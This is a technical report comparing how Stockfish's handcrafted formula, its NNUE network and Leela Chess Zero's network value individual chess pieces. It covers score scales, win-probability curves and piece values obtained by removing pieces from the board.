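# Comparing how handcrafted and neural chess evaluators value individual pieces

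## How chess programs score a position

Nearly all chess programs, also called engines, choose their moves with two components, a search and an evaluator. The search tries out moves, the replies to them, and so on, building a tree of positions that could arise from the one on the board. The evaluator scores a single position without looking ahead. Because the search can rarely follow a line of play all the way to checkmate or a draw, the evaluator scores the position where the search stops. The program then works back through the tree, assuming that each side chooses the move with the best score for that side, and plays the move with the best resulting score.

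In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) describe the evaluator's score as an estimate of how desirable a position is, for example the result to expect if both sides play correctly. Programs usually show this score in pawns or centipawns. A centipawn was once a hundredth of a pawn, but since version 15.1, Stockfish, a free program that has long led the rating lists, has based a score of +1 on the likelihood of winning instead.

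Beginners learn a simple evaluator along with the rules of chess. A pawn counts 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no value because a player cannot continue without it. Subtracting the total for Black's pieces from the total for White's shows who is ahead. If White has a rook, Black has a bishop and a pawn, and their other pieces are equal, White leads by 5 − (3 + 1) = 1.

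A material count needs no special method to explain, because a rook adds 5 in every position. This also makes the count crude. A rook shut in behind its own king is much less useful than one on a file with no pawns in its way, but both count as 5. Stronger evaluators score the two differently, so a rook no longer has a single value that anyone can look up.

### The handcrafted evaluator

For most of its history Stockfish used a formula that people wrote and tuned by hand. Pálsson and Björnsson set it out as a plain sum over 13 terms, each with a weight of 1:

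score(*s*) = *c*₁(*s*) + *c*₂(*s*) + … + *c*₁₃(*s*)

Here *s* is the position and each *c* is a number that measures one aspect of it.

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | each piece, by its type and its square |
| Imbalance | particular combinations of pieces, above all a pair of bishops |
| Pawns | weaknesses such as two pawns on one file, or a pawn with no neighbours |
| Knights | good posts, such as a central square that enemy pawns cannot attack |
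| Bishops | good posts and long diagonals, less a penalty for own pawns in the way |
| Rooks | files free of pawns, less a penalty for a trapped rook |
| Queens | a penalty for exposure to pins and discovered attacks |
| Mobility | how many useful squares each piece can reach |
| King safety | pawn cover around the king and enemy attacks near it |
| Threats | attacks on enemy pieces, above all poorly defended ones |
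| Passed pawns | pawns with no enemy pawn to stop their advance |
| Space | safe squares in the centre, behind or around one's own pawns |
| Winnable | a correction for positions that are hard to win |

The details are public. Stockfish's source code of 2022 still contains this evaluator alongside the neural one (the developers removed it in Stockfish 16.1). The code works with two values throughout, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, because the same feature can matter more at one stage than at the other. It adds up White's terms, subtracts Black's, and blends the two totals:

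score = φ · *M* + (1 − φ) · σ · *E*

*M* is the middlegame total and *E* the endgame total. The phase φ depends on the material left on the board and falls from 1 towards 0 as the players exchange pieces. The factor σ, part of the Winnable term, shrinks the endgame score in endings that the stronger side often fails to win, such as those where each side has one bishop and the bishops move on opposite colours. For instance, a rook on a file without pawns adds 49 of the program's internal units to the middlegame total and 26 to the endgame total. When φ is 0.5 and σ is 1, it adds 37.5 to the combined score.

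That bonus is only one part of what the rook brings in. Its full worth is spread like this:

rook's worth = its part of Material + Rooks + Mobility + King safety + Threats + Passed pawns + Space + Winnable

Most of a rook's score comes from material. In the middlegame, the Mobility term subtracts 60 units for a rook with no squares to go to and adds 67 for one with fourteen; in the endgame, the range is −82 to +175. The Rooks term subtracts 55 middlegame units if the rook is hemmed in beside its own king, and 110 if that king can no longer castle. A rook behind a passed pawn of its own side can raise the pawn's bonus. The rook also affects the Space term, which multiplies the number of safe squares by a weight that grows with the number of pieces a side still has.

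The 2022 program can print all 13 terms for any position. The "Rooks" row includes only the file bonuses, the trapped-rook penalties and a small bonus for bearing on the area around the enemy king, combined for all the rooks of one colour. No row gives the value of an individual rook, such as one on d1.

The d1 rook's share of the score can be worked out from the code for some terms, but not for king safety, because that term involves multiplication. To judge the danger to a king, the code counts the enemy pieces that attack the area around it, adds up a weight for each (76 for a knight, 45 for a rook) and multiplies the count by the sum. A lone rook adds 1 × 45 = 45 points of danger. If a knight is already attacking, the danger starts at 76, and adding the rook raises it to 2 × (76 + 45) = 242, a gain of 166. The code doesn't determine whether the rook is worth 45 points or 166, because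 the extra points belong to the two pieces jointly.

Later steps make the pieces' contributions even harder to separate. The code adds several other items to the danger total, subtracts 873 if the attacker has no queen, then squares the result and divides by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty. A danger of 1,000 lowers the defender's score by 244 units, while 2,000 lowers it by 976. When material and pawns alone put one side far enough ahead, the code skips mobility, king safety and most of the other positional terms to save time. A patient reader can follow every line of the formula, but it still leaves open how much of the score to credit to any one piece.

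### The neural network in Stockfish

NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network", is the small network that replaced this formula. Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish's developers adopted it in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the program with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 of 60,000 fast games against the program with the handcrafted formula. The network's makers trained it without rules about outposts or open files, using millions of positions that each had a score from a search of moderate depth. They adjusted its internal weights until its output came close to those scores.

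Stockfish's neural network first turns the board into two long lists of yes-or-no inputs, one for each king. Each input stands for a combination of the king's square, another piece and that piece's square, such as a white king on g1 and a black knight on e4. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) gives the length of each list in the early network as 41,024, which is 64 king squares times 641 codes for a piece on a square. Almost all the inputs are off at any moment, because each list has only one switched on for each piece other than the kings, at most 30.

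The first layer of the network stores a column of weights for every input, 256 numbers long in that early version. To process a position it adds up the columns of the inputs that are on:

**a** = **b** + Σ **W**ᵢ (over all inputs *i* that are on)

where **b** is a fixed list of starting values. This is the step that makes the network "efficiently updatable". When a knight moves, one input goes off and another comes on, so the program subtracts one column and adds one, and leaves the rest of the sum alone. A capture means one more subtraction. Only a king move is expensive, because every input on that king's list refers to the square it has just left; the developers' notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026) confirm that any king move still forces a full recalculation. Speed matters here because the search calls the evaluator so often. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18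 can search more than 500 million positions a second.

So far the network has only added numbers, so a rook's contribution would be easy to isolate. The network then clips each sum, so anything below zero becomes zero and anything above a ceiling becomes the ceiling. Suppose one sum is −5 and a rook raises it to −1. Both values clip to zero, so the rook has no effect through this sum. If another piece had already raised the sum to +3, the rook would raise it to +7 and its full effect would pass through. This interaction can arise between any pieces on the board, in any of hundreds of sums, unlike the one in the king-safety formula, which was designed for rooks and knights in particular.

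A few much smaller layers then reduce the sums to a single number. In Stockfish 14's network, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, the first layer produced 512 sums for each side, and the next layers produced 16 values, then 32, then 1. The first layer has since grown. Stockfish's source file *nnue architecture*, from a version shortly before the changes of 2025, lists 3,072 sums, followed by layers of 15 and 32.

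Some of the first layer's outputs bypass the small layers and go straight into the final score. They work like a piece-square table, an old device in chess programming that stores a value for each kind of piece on each square, except that here the value also depends on where the kings stand. The developers added this path to help the network learn positions with unequal material. When Stockfish prints the network's score for inspection, the code in *nnue misc* splits it into a "Material" part from the direct path and a "Positional" part from the small layers. With inputs of the kind described so far, the direct path is a plain sum, so a rook's share of the material part has a definite size, but the positional part can't be broken down this way.

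The small layers also exist in eight versions, and the program chooses one based on the number of pieces on the board. It subtracts one from the piece count, kings included, divides by four and drops the remainder. With 29 to 32 pieces the result is 7, with 25 to 28 it is 6, and so on down to 0. Exchanging pieces, or removing one for an experiment, can therefore change which set of weights the program uses.

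Before Stockfish 18, released in 2026, every input described one piece in relation to a king. That version added "threat inputs". Each represents a pair of pieces, with the first attacking the square the second stands on, according to the developers' note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). A rook on d1 that attacks a bishop on d7 now activates an input for that pair, whereas the earlier network had to compute the connection in its later layers. In February 2026 the developers removed the pairs in which the attacked piece is a king, which made the network 13 megabytes smaller without failing their test for lost strength, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, removed more threat inputs as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns.

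These additions let a piece affect more inputs. In the older networks, a rook activated one input on each king's list. In the newer ones, it also activates the input for every pair it belongs to, and it keeps other pairs inactive by blocking attacks, such as the pair formed by a bishop and the piece it would attack if the rook were not between them.

### Leela's network and search

Volunteers started Leela Chess Zero (Leela) in 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's network is far larger than NNUE and normally runs on a graphics processor. Since 2022 it has been a transformer, a kind of network that here treats the board as 64 items, one for each square, and computes how they affect one another. For each position, the network produces an evaluation and a probability for every legal move. The search favours moves that the network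 rates as likely or that have turned out well so far, and it averages the evaluation of each new position into those of the positions that led there. Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish and relies more heavily on the evaluation of each one. Its recent networks reportedly play at grandmaster strength with a single evaluation per move. There is also evidence that the network itself does some look-ahead, so the evaluator and the search are not entirely separate.

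The two neural programs are also related. Stockfish 19's developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of positions they trained on. If NNUE and Leela value a piece similarly, that may be because NNUE was trained on Leela's scores.

### Same verdict, different pieces

An evaluator's overall score for a position shows which side stands better and by how much. Suppose the handcrafted formula and the NNUE network both score a middlegame position at +0.4, a slight edge for White. Most of the formula's score might come from a rook on an open file. In the network's evaluation, the rook might add little, and most of the score might come from a knight that Black cannot drive away. A player who saw only the overall scores would conclude that the evaluators agree, but a trade of knights could lower the network's score and leave the formula's unchanged.

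Comparing how evaluators value individual pieces requires an attribution for each piece, a number that measures how much it contributed to the score. If scores are counted from White's side, White's pieces will mostly receive positive numbers and Black's negative ones. For the beginner's count, the attributions are the textbook piece values. The king-safety formula and the clipped sums in NNUE have no such list of values, so anyone who wants attributions from them has to choose a rule for dividing up what several pieces contribute together. With such a rule, one can check whether the same pieces account for the score when two evaluators both rate White as slightly better.

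## Choosing two evaluators and putting their scores on one scale

A current version of Stockfish can't serve as the handcrafted evaluator in a comparison with Leela, because both engines now use neural networks. Stockfish relied on a handcrafted formula for a long time, but version 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without it. Stockfish's announcement lists the removal of the formula and of "Use NNUE", an option that had let users turn the network off.

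### An older Stockfish with both evaluators

Every Stockfish release from version 12 (2020) to version 16 (June 2023) contains both the formula and a network. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* page dates the formula's removal to version 16, which is one release too early. Stockfish's announcement of version 16 doesn't mention the removal, and a forum post by Soszynski in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* places it in the development version of 11 July 2023, eleven days after version 16 came out.

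Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons for removing the handcrafted formula. They had kept it frozen since version 12. It took up about a quarter of the code, and removing it weakened the program by only roughly 2 points of Elo, the rating scale for chess strength. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the formula was about 250 Elo weaker than the network. Because the formula was frozen, choosing among these releases mostly means choosing a network.

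Pálsson and Björnsson chose version 14.1, the latest when they did their work. For *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* they drew 100,000 positions at random from a data set that Leela had generated, and computed two static scores (scores without search) for each, one from the formula and one from the network. This is the cleanest pair available. Both numbers come from one program, in one internal unit, and neither depends on the computer or on how long the program ran. (Both also count from the side to move, so anyone who wants scores from White's side has to reverse the sign when it is Black's turn.)

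A version with both evaluators may return the formula's score even with the network switched on. According to the developers' note, the formula was last used to score positions that a difference in material had nearly decided, because its speed mattered more there than its accuracy. Removing a queen creates such a position. A researcher who asks the program for its ordinary evaluation could therefore end up comparing the formula with itself, so it is safer to call the network directly.

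### Training data in common

Leela influenced Stockfish's training well before version 19. In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish had begun to use a network trained on Leela's data. For version 14, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish itself. According to a forum post by McMonigle in *NNUE training set generation*, Leela scored most of the positions. Version 16 still used Leela's data.

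So if Leela and a recent Stockfish network agree on a piece's value, that is weak evidence that they arrived at it separately. A disagreement is more informative because it remained after training that pushed the smaller network towards Leela's scores, though it may only reflect the smaller network's inability to reproduce those scores. The interpretation of any published comparison of Stockfish with Leela, including the one this report discusses later, therefore depends on which version of Stockfish it used.

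The handcrafted formula was developed independently of Leela, since people wrote it and tuned it through test games. But it was probably the evaluator in many of the searches that supplied training scores for the early NNUE networks. By version 14, Leela had become the main source of those scores, so the network in 14.1 should reflect the formula less than the network in version 12 does, which makes 14.1 the better choice in that respect. However, its network and Leela aren't two independent checks on the formula. If both value a knight more highly than the formula does, their agreement is closer to one observation than two.

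### Scores with and without search

Most players see an engine's score only after a search, and in Stockfish that score comes from a position several moves ahead. A knight that matters now may have been captured by then, and its contribution may appear only as an extra pawn.

The search also introduces settings unrelated to the evaluator. Stockfish's guide to its scores includes advice on processor threads, memory and the number of moves to analyse at once, because these affect the result. Even setting the "depth", the number of half-moves a search looks ahead, doesn't fix the amount of computation, because Stockfish discards most moves early and extends a few lines well past the nominal depth. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. Leela evaluates positions in batches on its graphics processor. Giving the two programs equal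 time, equal depth or an equal number of positions would favour one of them in each case.

Since version 16, Stockfish has reported a score near 200 pawns when its search reaches an ending that its endgame tables list as won. The exact figure encodes the distance to that ending in half-moves, not the size of an advantage.

Comparing whole programs is still the right choice for someone who wants to know which pieces lie behind an engine's advice. Static scores also have a weakness, because developers tune an evaluator to work inside a search, which normally plays out pending captures before scoring a position. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the network's score reflects threats such as forks, where one piece attacks two others, while the formula needs look-ahead to detect them. In a position full of captures, a static comparison therefore includes errors in the formula's score that its search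 would correct. Quiet positions, with no capture or check pending, avoid much of this problem and are the best place to begin.

Leela can also run without search, but a comparison with Stockfish's static score needs the network's evaluation, not its move probabilities. Leela's developers train the evaluation to predict the final result of a game, and the move probabilities to match how often the search visited each move. The two can conflict. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the network's final output. In 97.0% of them, the evaluation gave a better chance of winning after the right move than after the network's final choice.

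Leela's network also takes the seven preceding board positions as input. A position set up by hand has no such history, and by default the program makes one up, as Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* explains. The setting that controls this has to stay the same throughout a comparison, or a piece's apparent value may include the effect of a changed history.

### What +1.00 has meant in Stockfish

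The formula and the network in Stockfish 14.1 use the same internal unit. Dividing either score by 208, the value the formula gives a pawn in the endgame, converts it to pawns. But a shared unit doesn't guarantee that equal scores represent equal advantages. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, a program can change its scores in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. If every network score were doubled and the search settings were scaled to match, Stockfish would still choose the same moves, but every piece would appear to be worth twice as much.

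The results of games provide a way to check the scale. In a note to the code, VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, listed the score at which Stockfish won half its games against itself, at the slower of the project's usual test speeds:

| Date | Internal units for a 50% chance of winning | In pawns of 208 units |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 237 | 1.13 |
| June 2021 | 240 | 1.15 |
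| April 2022 | 279 | 1.34 |
| July 2022 | 348 | 1.67 |

Stockfish had no network in June 2020, so the figure of 237 comes from the handcrafted formula. The 240 comes from a program that used a network, and the two scales were almost the same in mid-2021. A year later, the network's scores for the same chance of winning had grown by nearly half. Version 14.1 dates from October 2021, early in this drift, which is another reason to prefer it to later versions with both evaluators. However, these figures describe searched scores, and static scores may follow a somewhat different scale.

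Stockfish 15.1 ended the drift in the displayed score. The program now divides its internal score by a number that the developers refit from time to time, so that +1.00 always means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The release announcement applies this convention to the score a search reports. The source code from that period also uses the new divisor to print the terms of the handcrafted formula, although the developers had fitted the divisor to games played with the network. With the July 2022 divisor of 348, the formula's endgame pawn of 208 units would print as +0.60. Someone who read that as 0.6 of a pawn would conclude that the formula undervalues pawns.

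The divisor keeps changing. Nurnberg (2024) raised it from 328 to 345 in *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*. Nurnberg (2026) records in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* that it fell from 385 to 304 in September 2026, after which a position that had shown about +0.78 showed +1.00.

The divisor also depends on how much material is on the board. By the beginner's count, both sides together start with 78 points. Nurnberg's 2026 fit gives a divisor of about 283 at 78 points, 304 at 58 and 344 at 17. Removing a queen from a full board raises the divisor from 283 to about 297, so the displayed score would shrink by 5% even if the internal score stayed the same. Anyone who measures a piece's value by removing it should therefore work with internal scores, then convert the result using one fixed divisor.

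### Games between people and games between programs

A more familiar conversion comes from the chess site Lichess, which uses it to grade players' moves. In Lichess's explanation of its accuracy metric the formula produces a percentage. As a number between 0 and 1 it simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 *s*))

where *s* is the score in centipawns. Lichess calls the result a chance of winning, but the formula gives 0.5 for a level position, where many games end in draws. That only works as an expected score, which counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

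*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) describes how a contributor to the site found the constant. He started with the 87 million games played there in June 2022 and kept those in which both players were rated at least 2300 and the time control was at least eight minutes. He then removed games that ended abnormally or very quickly and fitted the curve to the remaining 75,000 data points.

Stockfish's own model has separate curves for wins and losses. With *x* as the displayed score in pawns, Nurnberg's 2026 fit at 58 points of material comes to

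win(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − *x*) / 0.199))

loss(*x*) = win(−*x*)

and draws make up the rest. The expected score is win(*x*) plus half the probability of a draw. The two models give very different results for the same number:

| Score | Lichess: expected score | Stockfish: win | Stockfish: draw | Stockfish: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| +0.40 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
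| +1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| +2.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At an evaluation of +1.00, Stockfish wins half its games against itself and draws nearly all the others, so its expected score is about ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A post in the forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* gives 0.7485, from the same calculation with the model of that time. The Lichess formula gives 0.59 for the same evaluation.

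Part of the gap comes from a change in how Stockfish defines a centipawn. The Lichess games date from June 2022, before the change, so the constant applies to the older scale, in which a pawn was 208 units. By July 2022, a 50% chance of winning required an advantage of 167 centipawns on that scale. Putting 167 into the Lichess formula gives 0.65, still well below 0.75.

Most of the remaining difference between the curves comes from the players. A strong program rarely loses from a level position and rarely fails to win a winning one, so its curve is nearly flat around zero and then climbs steeply. People make mistakes in both kinds of position, so their curve rises more gradually. In the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user asked about the mismatch, and another replied that both curves were probably still valid, for different purposes.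 *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* makes the more general point that an expected score always applies to a particular pool of players and a time control. A report that gives a piece's value in expected score should name the curve it used.

### Leela's scores

Leela's network produces probabilities, and the program turns them into centipawns because most chess interfaces expect them. For years it did so with a tangent. *Winning Percentage to Centipawns* (2019) records two versions of the formula:

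earlier: *s* = 290.68 × tan(3.096 × (*p* − 0.5))

2019: *s* = 111.71 × tan(1.562 × *Q*)

Here *p* is the expected score from 0 to 1, and *Q* is the same quantity on a scale from −1 to 1, so *Q* = 2*p* − 1. The tangent is fairly straight in the middle and steep towards the ends. In the 2019 version, a guaranteed win converts to +128 pawns. The new constants also changed ordinary scores substantially, with an expected score of 0.75 dropping from +2.84 pawns under the earlier formula to +1.11 under the 2019 one. Old game records that show Leela's scores in centipawns are therefore of little use without the version number.

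Since version 0.30, from 2023, Leela's default score has been WDL_mu, named after win, draw and loss. It follows Stockfish's convention that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, this made the two programs' scores directly comparable, and +1.00 is also roughly what White loses when a central pawn is missing at the start of the game.

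"Directly comparable" is true at +1.00, and less so elsewhere. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* prints a sample analysis with 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws and 28.1% losses, an expected score of 0.557. Suppose Leela's probabilities follow curves of the same form as Stockfish's, with a spread *b* in place of 0.199. Then a win probability *w* and a loss probability *l* determine the score:

*A* = ln((1 − *w*) / *w*) = (1 − *x*) / *b*

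*B* = ln((1 − *l*) / *l*) = (1 + *x*) / *b*

*x* = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*)

For the sample, *A* is 0.43 and *B* is 0.94, so *x* is about +0.38. On Stockfish's curve, +0.38 corresponds to an expected score of 0.52, with draws in about 96% of games. In the other program, the same score describes a game that either side could well win. The sample's spread is about 1.46, seven times Stockfish's.

Leela's settings can move the score further. Users can adjust its probabilities for players of a given rating or assume that one side is stronger. Both settings help in preparing for an opponent, but they add assumptions about the players to the evaluation. For a comparison of evaluators, the rating adjustment should stay at its default of 0, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, and the assumed difference in strength should be off.

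### Which unit to use

The internal unit is the natural choice for attributions from the two evaluators in one older Stockfish. The handcrafted evaluator adds up its terms in that unit, so a bonus for an open file stays the same whether White is level or far ahead. With expected score, the effect of the same centipawn loss depends on the position. Lichess notes that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in a level position but hardly matters in one that is already won or lost. In expected score, a queen is worth little more than a rook, because losing either usually loses the game. Shapley values also change with the unit.

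The internal unit is enough to rank the pieces by their value in each evaluator. Testing whether a knight is worth more in the network than in the handcrafted formula also requires both scores to be on the same scale, and the developers' figures for searched scores only suggest that they roughly are. A direct check is to compute both static scores for a large set of positions from games with known results, then fit the constant in the Lichess formula separately for each evaluator. If the fit gave 0.0040 for the handcrafted formula and 0.0050 for the network, +0.50 from the handcrafted formula and +0.40 from the network would represent the same advantage, because 0.0040 × 50 and 0.0050 × 40 both equal 0.20, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.55.

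Multiplying each evaluator's attributions by its own constant converts them to a common unit, log-odds (the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*)), while preserving their relative sizes within each evaluator. Leela's expected score converts directly with the same formula, although a prediction trained on Leela's games against itself still reflects a different pool of players.

Expected score is the better unit for a verdict on who stands better and by how much. Stockfish's win and draw probabilities help predict games between programs. For piece values meant for human players, the Lichess curve is closer to their games, and its constant fits the older unit that Stockfish 14.1 uses.

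### When two verdicts count as the same

Two evaluators almost never return exactly the same number, so "the same verdict" needs a tolerance. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the expected scores that the two evaluators give a position, both from the Lichess formula, with a separately fitted constant for each evaluator if one is available. The verdicts are the same if

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| ≤ *t*

where *t* is a tolerance that the researcher sets before computing any piece values. A value of 0.03 is reasonable. Near equality it allows a difference of about a third of a pawn.

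With the standard constant, scores of +0.40 and +0.55 become 0.537 and 0.550, which count as the same verdict. Scores of 0.00 and +1.00 become 0.500 and 0.591, which count as different verdicts. Scores of +6.00 and +7.00 are also a pawn apart, but they become 0.901 and 0.929 and count as the same verdict, which is sensible because White is winning easily either way.

Stockfish's self-play curve would be a poor basis for this test. A level position (0.00) and a slight edge (+0.40) are only 0.023 apart on that curve, so the test would treat them as the same. Around +1.00, where the curve is steepest, it would treat two scores only 0.05 of a pawn apart as different.

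Researchers have to set the tolerance before they look at the piece values. Otherwise, a researcher who finds a position where the formula credits a rook and the network credits a knight will want to keep it, and could widen the tolerance slightly to include it. It also helps to report how many positions were tried and how many passed.

For one part of their study, Pálsson and Björnsson selected positions the opposite way, choosing those where the formula clearly favored one side and the network clearly favored the other. They then inspected these positions by hand. This is a good way to find where one evaluator goes wrong, but it misses positions where the two agree for different reasons.

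## Valuing a piece by taking it off the board

The simplest way to value a piece is to score the position, take the piece off the board, score again and subtract. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, write this removal value as

*v*ₓ = *E*(*P*) − *E*(*P* \ *x*)

where *E*(*P*) is the score of position *P* and *E*(*P* \ *x*) is the score of the same position without piece *x*. Scores here count from White's side, so a useful Black piece gets a negative value.

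### The piece values Stockfish used to print

For almost five years, Stockfish could print removal values for its network. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, added them to "eval", a command that shows the static score of a position. sscg13 (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510*, took them out, so Stockfish 18 is the last release that has them.

A short loop in Stockfish's source code calculated the piece values. It scored the full board with the network. Then, for each piece other than a king, it removed the piece, scored the board again, subtracted the new score from the old one and put the piece back. The final version of the loop did the subtraction in internal units and converted the result to pawns using the divisor for the full board. This avoided the distortion that arises when removing a queen changes the divisor.

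Sobczyk demonstrated the command on a position with Black to move:

`3Qb1k1/1r2ppb1/pN1n2q1/Pp1Pp1Pr/4P2p/4BP2/4B1R1/1R5K b - - 11 40`

This is FEN, the standard text notation for a position. It lists the board row by row from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. By the beginner's count Black is a pawn ahead, 34 to 33. The handcrafted formula gives −1.00 and the network +1.54. On the Lichess curve those are expected scores of 0.41 and 0.64, so the two evaluators don't agree on the verdict here, but the position still shows how the method works. The network's removal values were:

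| White piece | Value | Black piece | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen d8 | +12.4 | Queen g6 | −5.04 |
| Rook g2 | +6.03 | Rook h5 | −4.02 |
| Rook b1 | +4.81 | Rook b7 | −3.89 |
| Bishop e3 | +4.79 | Bishop g7 | −3.32 |
| Bishop e2 | +4.54 | Bishop e8 | −1.62 |
| Knight b6 | +3.71 | Knight d6 | −4.82 |
| Pawn e4 | +2.33 | Pawn a6 | −1.81 |
| Pawn f3 | +1.54 | Pawn f7 | −1.19 |
| Pawn a5 | +1.16 | Pawn b5 | −0.91 |
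| Pawn d5 | +0.55 | Pawn e7 | −0.84 |
| Pawn g5 | +0.50 | Pawn e5 | +0.12 |
| | | Pawn h4 | +1.17 |
| Total | +42.36 | Total | −26.17 |

Removing White's queen would lower the score from +1.54 to −10.86, while removing Black's would raise it only to +6.58, so White's queen is worth more than twice as much as Black's in the network's evaluation.

The pawn on h4 is the oddest entry. It belongs to Black but has a positive value, so Black would be better off without it, since removing it would lower the score from +1.54 to +0.37. The handcrafted formula seems to value the same pawn quite differently. Its "Passed" row gives Black about 0.8 of a pawn, and only the Black pawns on b5 and h4 have no White pawn to stop them. However, this may not be a disagreement about passed pawns.

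But with the h4 pawn gone, Black's rook on h5 attacks White's king on h1, and it is Black's turn. No legal game can reach a position where the side to move can capture the king, so the network had no such positions to learn from. The figure of +1.17 is therefore poor evidence about the h4 pawn. The e5 pawn is a better example of a piece that hurts its owner, because it blocks Black's bishop on g7 and removing it leaves a legal position, but its value is only +0.12.

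### Why the values don't add up to the score

The 23 values add up to +16.19, more than ten times the score of +1.54. The mismatch is even clearer in the starting position, where the sum and the score have opposite signs. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* shows the network's values for the 30 pieces other than the kings, and they add up to −7.19, while the score is +0.10.

One cause is that pieces work together. In the handcrafted king-safety term, a knight and a rook attacking together add 242 points of danger. Taking off the rook removes 166 of those points, and taking off the knight removes 197, leaving 45. These removal values add up to 363 rather than 242 because each includes the 121 points that depend on both pieces.

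The error can also go the other way. Suppose two rooks guard the back row and one would be enough. Removing either changes almost nothing, so both get values near zero, even if losing both would allow mate. A removal value measures only how the score would change if one piece vanished while everything else stayed. Dividing the whole score among the pieces requires a different rule, such as the Shapley value.

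A piece's value also depends on whose turn it is. The starting position is symmetrical except that White moves first, yet all 15 of Black's values are larger than those of their White counterparts, by 17% in total. The switch between sets of small layers can't be the reason, because the network uses the same set for 31 pieces as for 32. A plausible explanation is that losing a piece hurts a side less if it can move at once. In Sobczyk's example, where Black is to move, most of White's pieces have the larger values.

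The handcrafted formula takes almost no account of whose turn it is, so its values for White's pieces in the starting position should nearly match those for Black's. If the network values all of one side's pieces more highly, the difference may only reflect whose turn it is. Scoring each position twice, once with each side to move, and averaging the results would reduce this effect where both versions are legal.

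### Getting the same values from the handcrafted formula

The "eval" command never printed a board of piece values for the handcrafted formula, but a researcher can get matching values from Stockfish 14.1 by deleting one piece at a time from the FEN and running the command on each result. Taking White's queen off d8, for example, changes the first group from `3Qb1k1` to `4b1k1`. Sobczyk's example needs 24 runs, one for the full board and one for each piece.

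The number to use is on the "Classical evaluation" line. The "Final evaluation" at the end of the output, +2.38 in this example, is the program's adjusted score and matches neither the formula's −1.00 nor the network's +1.54.

Subtracting the table of terms without the rook from the table with it, row by row, also shows how much of the rook's removal value came from material, mobility or king safety, a breakdown the network can't provide.

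Removing a piece also changes parts of the formula that have little to do with that piece, such as the phase φ, which weights the middlegame total against the endgame total. In Sobczyk's example, those totals are −1.03 and −2.14. If removing a queen lowered φ by 0.2, the score would move about 0.2 pawns in Black's favour even if neither total changed.

Removing the queen can also trigger the shortcut that skips mobility and king safety when one side is far ahead. The queen's removal value then includes whatever those terms contributed for all the other pieces. Anyone compiling the program can raise the threshold so that the shortcut never applies.

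### Twelve million removals

Tang and colleagues computed removal values on a much larger scale. They used Stockfish 17 with a search to depth 20, so their values reflect its search as well as its evaluator. One dataset contains 12.26 million values from 533,540 positions in 7,656 slow games played by grandmaster-level players in 2023. The other contains 11.67 million values from 6,925 games, at all speeds, by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen.

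*PAWN* credits the definition to Spinnato (2025), *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*. This is slightly misleading, because Spinnato computes Shapley values and warns that they don't equal the effect of removing a piece. *PAWN* uses the definition behind Stockfish's old command and adds a search.

To get general piece values, Tang and colleagues took the median for each type of piece in the 2023 games, averaged the sizes for White and Black, and divided by the pawn's value. They compared the results with a system by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and with values that DeepMind derived from AlphaZero's predictions of game results. The last row of this table adds the averages from the starting position, worked out from the values Stockfish printed:

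| Source | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, in centipawns | 153.5 | 505 | 543 | 578.5 | 789.5 |
| Tang and colleagues, pawn = 1 | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |
| AlphaZero | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Kaufman | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Stockfish network, starting position, no search | 1 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 4.56 | 7.66 |

The knight and bishop values closely match Kaufman's, but the rook and queen values are far too low. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because Stockfish has tied its score to the chance of winning since version 15.1. Once a player is down a knight or a bishop, the game is mostly lost, and losing more material changes the expected result less and less.

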